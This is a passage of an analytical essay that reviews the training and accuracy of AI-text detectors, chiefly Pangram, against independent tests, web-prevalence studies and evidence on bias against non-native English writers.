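None of these experiments measured the effect of mirroring alone. Emi and Spero trained every detector on mirrors, including the one before mining, so the fall from 2.29% to 0.02% shows the effect of adding mining to mirroring. Isolating the effect of mirroring would require training two detectors on the same human documents, one with mirrors and one with AI texts from generic prompts, and testing both on new prompts and domains. Emi and Spero conclude that combining mirroring with mining is necessary for industrial levels of accuracy, but they show only that it was sufficient for the levels they report.

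Mirroring has some indirect support. Park and colleagues found that more varied prompts improve detection, and every mirror prompt contains details from a different document. However, the wording around those details may vary much less.

With a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, the detector caught more than 99.6% of the text from each of seven open models that were not in its training data. It also caught at least 99.7% of the text from GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3, then recent releases. Emi and Spero generated the texts for those three in the same way as for their original benchmark, so the test changed the model but not the kind of prompt.

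Even with perfect matching, the classes would still differ in style, and Aerts confirms that the detector is meant to learn the model's style. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) cites a study in which text from a base model read as human while text from its instruction-tuned version did not. This fits the evidence from RAID that chat models share traces that base models lack. A detector trained on mirrors made with chat models will mostly learn those traces.

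### Edited text and newer models

A training set of human originals and complete AI copies has no examples of human essays that a model has polished. Such essays are common, and Gehring and Paaßen's detector did not reliably distinguish rewritten student essays from fully AI-written ones. Pangram trained version 3.0 of its detector, released in December 2025, on text edited using hundreds of prompts, such as "Make this more casual". It also replaced the two labels with four: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated (Pangram, 2025).

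Pangram 4 followed in July 2026. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that it is better at finding the boundary between human and AI passages and at detecting AI edits scattered through a human text. According to Ronacher (2026) in *Interpreting Pangram*, the company still makes training data by having a model read a human document and write a new text on the same topic, but the model also makes partial edits to the original. Most of the words in an edited document can still be the author's, so the topic and length match almost perfectly and the detector has to find the changes.

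According to the model card that Kharisma quotes, Pangram 4 divides long documents into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and labels each token human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It also produces an overall score,

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted).

A text scores 0.5 if the detector assigns all the probability to "AI-assisted", or if it splits the probability equally between "fully human" and "fully AI". A user therefore needs the labels as well as the number to tell whether a score of 0.5 indicates AI assistance or uncertainty.

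The company reports that Pangram 4 labels 0.01% of human student texts polished with AI tools as fully AI-generated, down from 0.18%. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says in EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* that mixed text is still the hardest case. In Ronacher's experience, people who use a model as a writing assistant often get a verdict of 100% AI on posts they regard as their own. Some of that disagreement is about what counts as AI writing, which better training data can't settle.

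Glickenhaus and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one document in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34% for fully human and fully AI text. They also report an AUROC of 0.9916, which cannot describe the same test. If one threshold catches 99.66% of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, those AI texts score higher than nearly every human text, so the AUROC must be at least 0.996. The reported AUROC presumably comes from harder texts or from a different output of the detector.

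Mirroring has not removed the need to retrain for new models. In 2024, Emi and Spero estimated that their detector would be the only one to maintain its performance as language models became more capable. In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that it had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released version 3.3 to correct this. The style changes that Druck measured between successive models may explain why such updates are still needed.

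Kharisma notes that Pangram 4 does worse than Pangram 3 on every part of DetectRL in the company's own tests. On one part, Pangram 4's F1 is 96.9, compared with 99.8 for a RoBERTa detector fine-tuned for the benchmark. But Dingfelder and Riess found thousands of stock openings and other giveaways in DetectRL. A detector fine-tuned on those texts can exploit the giveaways, so RoBERTa's higher score doesn't show that it would work better on other datasets.

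### Two independent comparisons

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared Pangram with two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an open RoBERTa detector. They built their corpus around 1,992 passages of news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The AI texts came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jabarian and Imas declared no financial conflicts of interest.

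On passages of medium length or longer, Pangram's false-positive and miss rates were both close to zero. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without detecting much less AI text. RoBERTa wrongly flagged up to 78% of the human texts, according to a later summary of the study, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

For their main results, Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the threshold that maximised its recall minus its false-positive rate. This favours the detectors, because an ordinary user has no labelled texts for finding that threshold. But Pangram's errors also stayed near zero at thresholds the researchers set independently. It remained accurate when they ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a tool that disguises AI writing, and its errors rose only slightly on short passages.

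Epoch AI, a research organisation, paired human texts with AI ones, much as Pangram does in training, but tested a less familiar condition by asking models to imitate particular authors. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, all from before 2022 and split equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages per author, one in the author's style after seeing samples of their work, and one from only a basic prompt on the same topic.

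The versions of the detectors were those available in June 2026, including Pangram 3.3.2. The table counts their errors.

| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI texts from basic prompts missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI imitations missed, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Imitations of fiction missed, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Imitations of blogs missed, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
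| Imitations of scientific writing missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Pangram caught every AI text from a basic prompt but missed a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing. Both conditions used the same generators, topics and detector, and Epoch AI trimmed titles and headings from all the passages. The difference must come from the request to imitate and the samples included with it.

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss because none of the passages had two authors. If "Mixed" counts as a detection instead, Pangram's miss rate on all the imitations falls from 10.1% to 6.1%. A teacher who saw "Mixed" would probably look more closely at the essay, so the lower figure may be more relevant in practice.

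Most of the imitations Pangram missed were Gemini's. It missed 20 of Gemini's 99, compared with 5 each of Claude's and GPT-5.5's. It missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, but the sample is small, so the true rate is uncertain. The company's own tests had also found a weakness on text from Gemini models. Kharisma reports that version 3.3.2 missed 5.1% of this text in those tests and Pangram 4 missed 0.5%.

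AI-generated scientific writing may be harder to detect because the genre's conventions leave less room for a recognisable style, as in the medical summaries that Shaib and colleagues studied. If human and AI text are already similar, a model that copies an author's habits has to change its writing less to match the author's.

A peculiarity of Pangram's mirrors probably doesn't fully explain why it missed scientific imitations. GPTZero missed almost the same number, although Epoch AI says it relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies within a text. Imitation seems to remove evidence that quite different detectors use.

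### The company's figures and the outside ones

*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version of the detector missed 0.00% of 48,443 AI-written academic texts. This is compatible with Epoch AI's results, in which Pangram missed none of the 99 scientific texts from basic prompts. The company's figure is probably accurate for the kind of prompts it uses, but it doesn't show how often Pangram misses texts from other kinds of prompts.

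One of the company's own tests probably comes closer to ordinary use. Pangram 3.3 missed 1.50% of a random sample of 2,536 texts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put their own questions to chatbots. Some of the missed texts may be short conversational replies, which are harder to classify anyway.

Epoch AI's test predates Pangram 4, so it is unclear whether the newer version would catch more of the imitations. Outside researchers have since tested Pangram 4.1 on other text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), it produced no false positives but missed 3.3% of fully AI documents, about ten times the rate the company reports for Pangram 4.

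Detectors are also hard to evaluate on texts whose origin is unknown. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of these Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human. GPTZero missed about 10% of AI texts in Emi and Spero's benchmark, so it may have missed some here that Pangram caught, but the comparison alone can't show which detector was right.

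The outside tests support Pangram's low false-positive rate more firmly than its recall, although most are too small to check the exact figure. If a detector makes no errors on n independent texts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, that is 0.6%, though the passages are not fully independent because each author contributed five. Confirming a rate of 0.0041% would take about 73,000 human texts with no errors, as Kharisma also calculates.

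Old published texts might also be unusually easy for Pangram. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026) raises the possibility that the detector has memorised human texts from its training data. Emi and Spero's pool included 7 million examples from books and 3 million scientific papers, so it could contain work by some of Epoch AI's well-known authors. Memorisation can't explain the 0.02% that Emi and Spero measured on documents they kept out of training, unless the pool contained many duplicates.

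A false positive rate measured on whole documents may not apply to excerpts. The essayist Freddie deBoer had to defend a section of about 300 words that Pangram labelled 100% AI. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000words, Pangram labelled all of it human, including that section. deBoer says in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026) that he used no AI. According to the model card for Pangram 4, a passage can get a different verdict alone than inside a longer text. Someone who suspects an author can test several passages and report only the one that Pangram flags, so false accusations could be more common than the published rate.

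*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides a larger outside check on Pangram 4's false positives. The detector flagged 2 of 20,100 old web pages, compared with about one expected at the company's false-positive rate of 0.0041%.

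## Old web pages flagged as AI

The easiest way to be sure that a person wrote a text is to choose an old enough one. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues used this idea to measure false positives on more than a million web pages. They mainly wanted to estimate how much of the public web contains AI-generated or AI-edited text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. The pages came from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and each had at least 500 characters of main text.

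They ran an open Pangram detector, built on the small language model Llama-3.2-3B, on every page, and ran Binoculars on the English pages. Pangram charges by the word for its commercial detector, Pangram 4, so they used it only on a small sample. The company supplied credits for this but had no say in the research.

### The control crawls

Thirty of the crawls date from before January 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already produced some text on the web, but Visokay and colleagues assume the amount was negligible, so they use these crawls as controls and count every flag in them as a false positive. If a few of the pages did contain AI text, the measured false-positive rate is slightly too high, which makes the estimates for later years slightly too low.

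The open model's threshold for English had been set to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On the control pages, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones (English and at least one other language). Binoculars flagged 3.0% and 2.8%, respectively. Bilingual pages made up about a quarter of the pages with English, but these rates imply that they produced about two thirds of the open model's false positives on those pages.

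To check that the flagged pages were human-written, the researchers drew 670 pages at random from each control crawl, 20,100 old pages in total, and ran Pangram 4 on them. The open model had flagged 1,593 of these pages. Pangram 4 flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed only 4% of the AI texts that the open model caught, so it should have flagged roughly 1,500 of the 1,593 pages if they had been AI-generated. Some of the pages may have been among the old human documents that Pangram uses for training, but probably not most of them.

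The comparison also shows that the pages can be classified. Hard negative mining might explain why Pangram's commercial detector does so much better, but this is only a guess, because the two detectors differ in other ways too.

### What triggers the flags

False-positive rates varied with the kind of page, and the two open detectors had high rates on different kinds. This table covers the 1.3 million control pages in English only.

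| Control pages | Open Pangram model | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least central sites | 2.7% | 2.9% |

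Central sites are those that many other well-connected sites link to, such as WordPress.org and Wix.

The open model's false positives also clustered by site. Visokay and colleagues say one would expect this if the detector responds to a site's template, the material repeated from page to page, rather than to the content of the text. The software that extracted the main text should have removed most menus and login forms, but standard product descriptions or notices could remain.

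Templates could also explain the high rate on the most central sites. Only about 900 sites are in that group in each crawl, so a single template can affect many of the sampled pages. But pages on one site often also share an author, a subject and an editor, any of which could produce clusters of flagged pages. A better test would be to delete the repeated material and run the detector again.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) made a similar comparison when they ran detectors on essays from applications to an American master's programme. Before their main analysis, they removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks without changing the applicants' own words. This changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Some of the 865 may have been AI-written, so not all of these changes were necessarily corrections.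 The results still show that the material around an essay can affect a detector's label, which makes the template explanation more plausible.

The threshold may also have been wrong for some bilingual pages. Common Crawl's language tags describe the whole page, including menus and footers, so a Japanese article with an English menu could count as bilingual. The researchers scored all bilingual pages with the threshold for English, so some of the 28.5% may be text in languages that threshold was not meant for. Detectors can fail badly on an unfamiliar language. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh, and its AUROC was 0.292, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

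Whatever triggers the open model does not seem to trigger Binoculars. Across 1.77 million control pages containing English, both detectors flagged the same page 5,278 times, compared with about 5,422 expected by chance. If some human pages read like AI text, the overlap would probably be larger.

This suggests counting only the pages that both detectors flag, which is easy to do. It would reduce the false-positive rate on these old pages from about 10% to 0.3%. On RAID, recall would fall from 72% for the open model alone to 58% for the pair. Recall would probably fall much more on recent web pages, because Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13% of the pages that the open model flagged in the latest crawls. Some of the remaining pages are the open model's false positives, but Binoculars also misses a lot of text from newer models, as the Waterloo thesis found.

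### How false positives distort an estimate

Prevalence is the share of pages that really contain AI text. A detector's flags come partly from those pages and partly from human ones, so

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

Suppose that 10% of pages contain AI text and the detector catches 90% of them. The table shows how the detector would classify 10,000 pages at the open model's two false-positive rates.

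| | English-only rate (4.5%) | Bilingual rate (28.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages flagged, of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Human pages flagged, of 9,000 | 405 | 2,565 |
| Flagged share of all pages | 13% | 35% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 26% |

Reporting the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it by 25 percentage points for the bilingual pages and 3 points for the others. With the same amount of AI text on both kinds of page, the bilingual ones would appear to have more than twice as much.

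If both error rates are known, the formula can be solved for prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

For the bilingual pages, this gives (0.3465 − 0.285) / (0.9 − 0.285) = 10%, the correct prevalence. This method, called the Rogan–Gladen correction, works only if the error rates were measured on the same kind of text. Using the benchmark's false-positive rate of 1% for the bilingual pages would give a prevalence of 38%.

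An error in the estimated recall also affects the prevalence estimates. The open model had trained on part of a collection called EditLens and did almost perfectly on the rest. Including those results would have raised its estimated recall on fully AI-generated English text from about 73% to 90%, so Visokay and colleagues left them out. They calculate that including them would have made the prevalence estimates about a fifth too low.

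Low recall also magnifies other errors because it shrinks the denominator. The open model's recall on non-English text was only 36%. At that recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would change the estimated prevalence by almost three points.

### Correcting for errors that vary

The false-positive rate depends on the kind of page, so a single correction would be wrong for most of the web. The researchers therefore grouped pages by language, length, web address and how central the site is. They used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data, to estimate the prevalence in each group together with the detectors' error rates. Most of the information about false positives comes from the control crawls, and most of the information about recall from labelled benchmarks. For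 groups with few pages, the model also uses data from similar groups. The researchers then weighted each group by its share of all eligible pages in each crawl.

An estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The figure was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English.

That interval is narrow because its calculation assumes that the model's structure is correct. The control crawls end in 2021, and there is no equally large collection of newer pages known to be written by people. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2021, the increase could come from more AI text or from changes in human pages that produce more false positives, and the flags alone are not enough to tell which.

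The researchers let each error rate change once after the control period, by a limited amount. When they allowed no change, the estimate for August 2026 rose to 27.7%, but the model fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial, they let the false-positive rate drift gradually, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The rise since 2021 is clear, but its exact size depends on an assumption that the researchers can't fully check with the data.

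In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with abstracts of scholarly papers. Neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of the newer abstracts were probably written with AI help, so the researchers rightly avoid calling these false positives.

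Pangram flagged 26.6% of the newer abstracts in theology and 2.1% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues see such differences as evidence that detector errors depend on a field's writing style, since abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, as a lasting bias against the style of these fields would have led them to do. Greater use of AI in those fields seems a better explanation, although the way people in them write may also have changed.

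This kind of correction estimates how many pages contain AI text, but it doesn't identify which ones. If only 26% of flags are correct, the correction doesn't change that. That may be acceptable in a study of the web, but it would be a serious problem for a student whose essay the detector flags.

### Non-native English writers

Early detectors were especially likely to mistake the work of non-native English writers for AI text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays written by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English test, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

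Those 18 essays had especially low perplexity, and Liang and colleagues argue that this is why detectors flagged them. People with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common words, which a language model can easily predict.

Detectors flagged fewer of the non-native writers' essays after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, and more of the American essays after the words were simplified. This is good evidence that wording affects detection, though ChatGPT may have changed more than the vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about non-native writers as a group, because the two sets of essays also differed in topic, purpose and the writers' age.

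Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, replied with its own analysis. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that the company found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum length. Although Turnitin was assessing its own product, the result is plausible because short texts generally cause more errors.

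Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, questioned the explanation. They measured the log-perplexity of essays in Czech and found an average of 3.48 for non-native writers and 3.19 for native schoolchildren, the opposite of the pattern in English. Using the same language model, they reproduced the English pattern on Liang and colleagues' essays, with averages of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones.

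Their explanation is that learners' limited vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, while their grammatical mistakes make it less so. Czech has many more word endings to get wrong, so the mistakes have the larger effect. Non-native writing therefore does not always have low perplexity.

Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three types of detector. The simplest, which used only word frequencies, flagged 8.7% of the non-native essays and 6.2% of the schoolchildren's, a difference that chance could explain. But it also flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. The human-written texts it was trained on came mostly from newspapers and magazines. For this detector, an unfamiliar kind of text led to far more false accusations than the writer's first language did.

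The best recent evidence for English comes from the admissions essays, because Isley and colleagues could use the same kind of control as the web study. They had 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, each with about five essays, and treated every essay from before ChatGPT as human. GPTZero labelled 0.1 to 0.3% of those essays as AI with high confidence, depending on the year, and Pangram labelled at most 0.1% as AI. They found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

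This is a large improvement on the 61.3% of 2023, but applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than most learners. GPTZero also misclassified only a few dozen of the old essays, so a moderate difference between the groups would be hard to detect.

In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The international applicants probably did use AI more, because the result for the old essays makes bias an unlikely explanation. With the detectors of 2023, bias alone could have produced a gap like that.

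Counting "mixed" labels as AI use raises Pangram's false-positive rate to between 1.4% and 2.8% per essay. In the worst year, it flagged at least one essay from 11.9% of applicants. If each applicant had five essays, each with an independent 2.8% chance of being flagged, about 13% of applicants would have at least one flagged (1 − 0.972^5). The errors were therefore spread over many applicants rather than concentrated among a few whose style triggered the detector. False positives on web pages, by contrast, clustered by site.

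Comparisons between groups of writers always leave some doubt, because the groups write about different things. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions of the same manuscripts corrected by native speakers. The manuscripts came from an editing company. Of the 13 detectors they tested, Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, while a simple measure of how highly a language model ranks each word flagged all of them.

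These extremes arise partly because the researchers converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, a method that suits some detectors much better than others. The effect of editing is more informative. Improving the English lowered the false-positive rate of a detector trained on MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. The paper gives somewhat different sizes for these changes elsewhere, but the directions are the same.

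Older results still influence the discussion. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, gives median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones across six experiments. A review can only describe the detectors its underlying studies tested. These figures are close to those of Liang and colleagues and far from those Isley and colleagues measured with current commercial detectors. A university that uses one of the older open detectors could still see similar rates.

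A low false-positive rate on old essays applies only to text in a similar condition. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set the thresholds of nine detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human documents, then altered both the human and the AI documents. In the worst cases, the detectors flagged 98% of the altered human documents in one collection and all of them in another.
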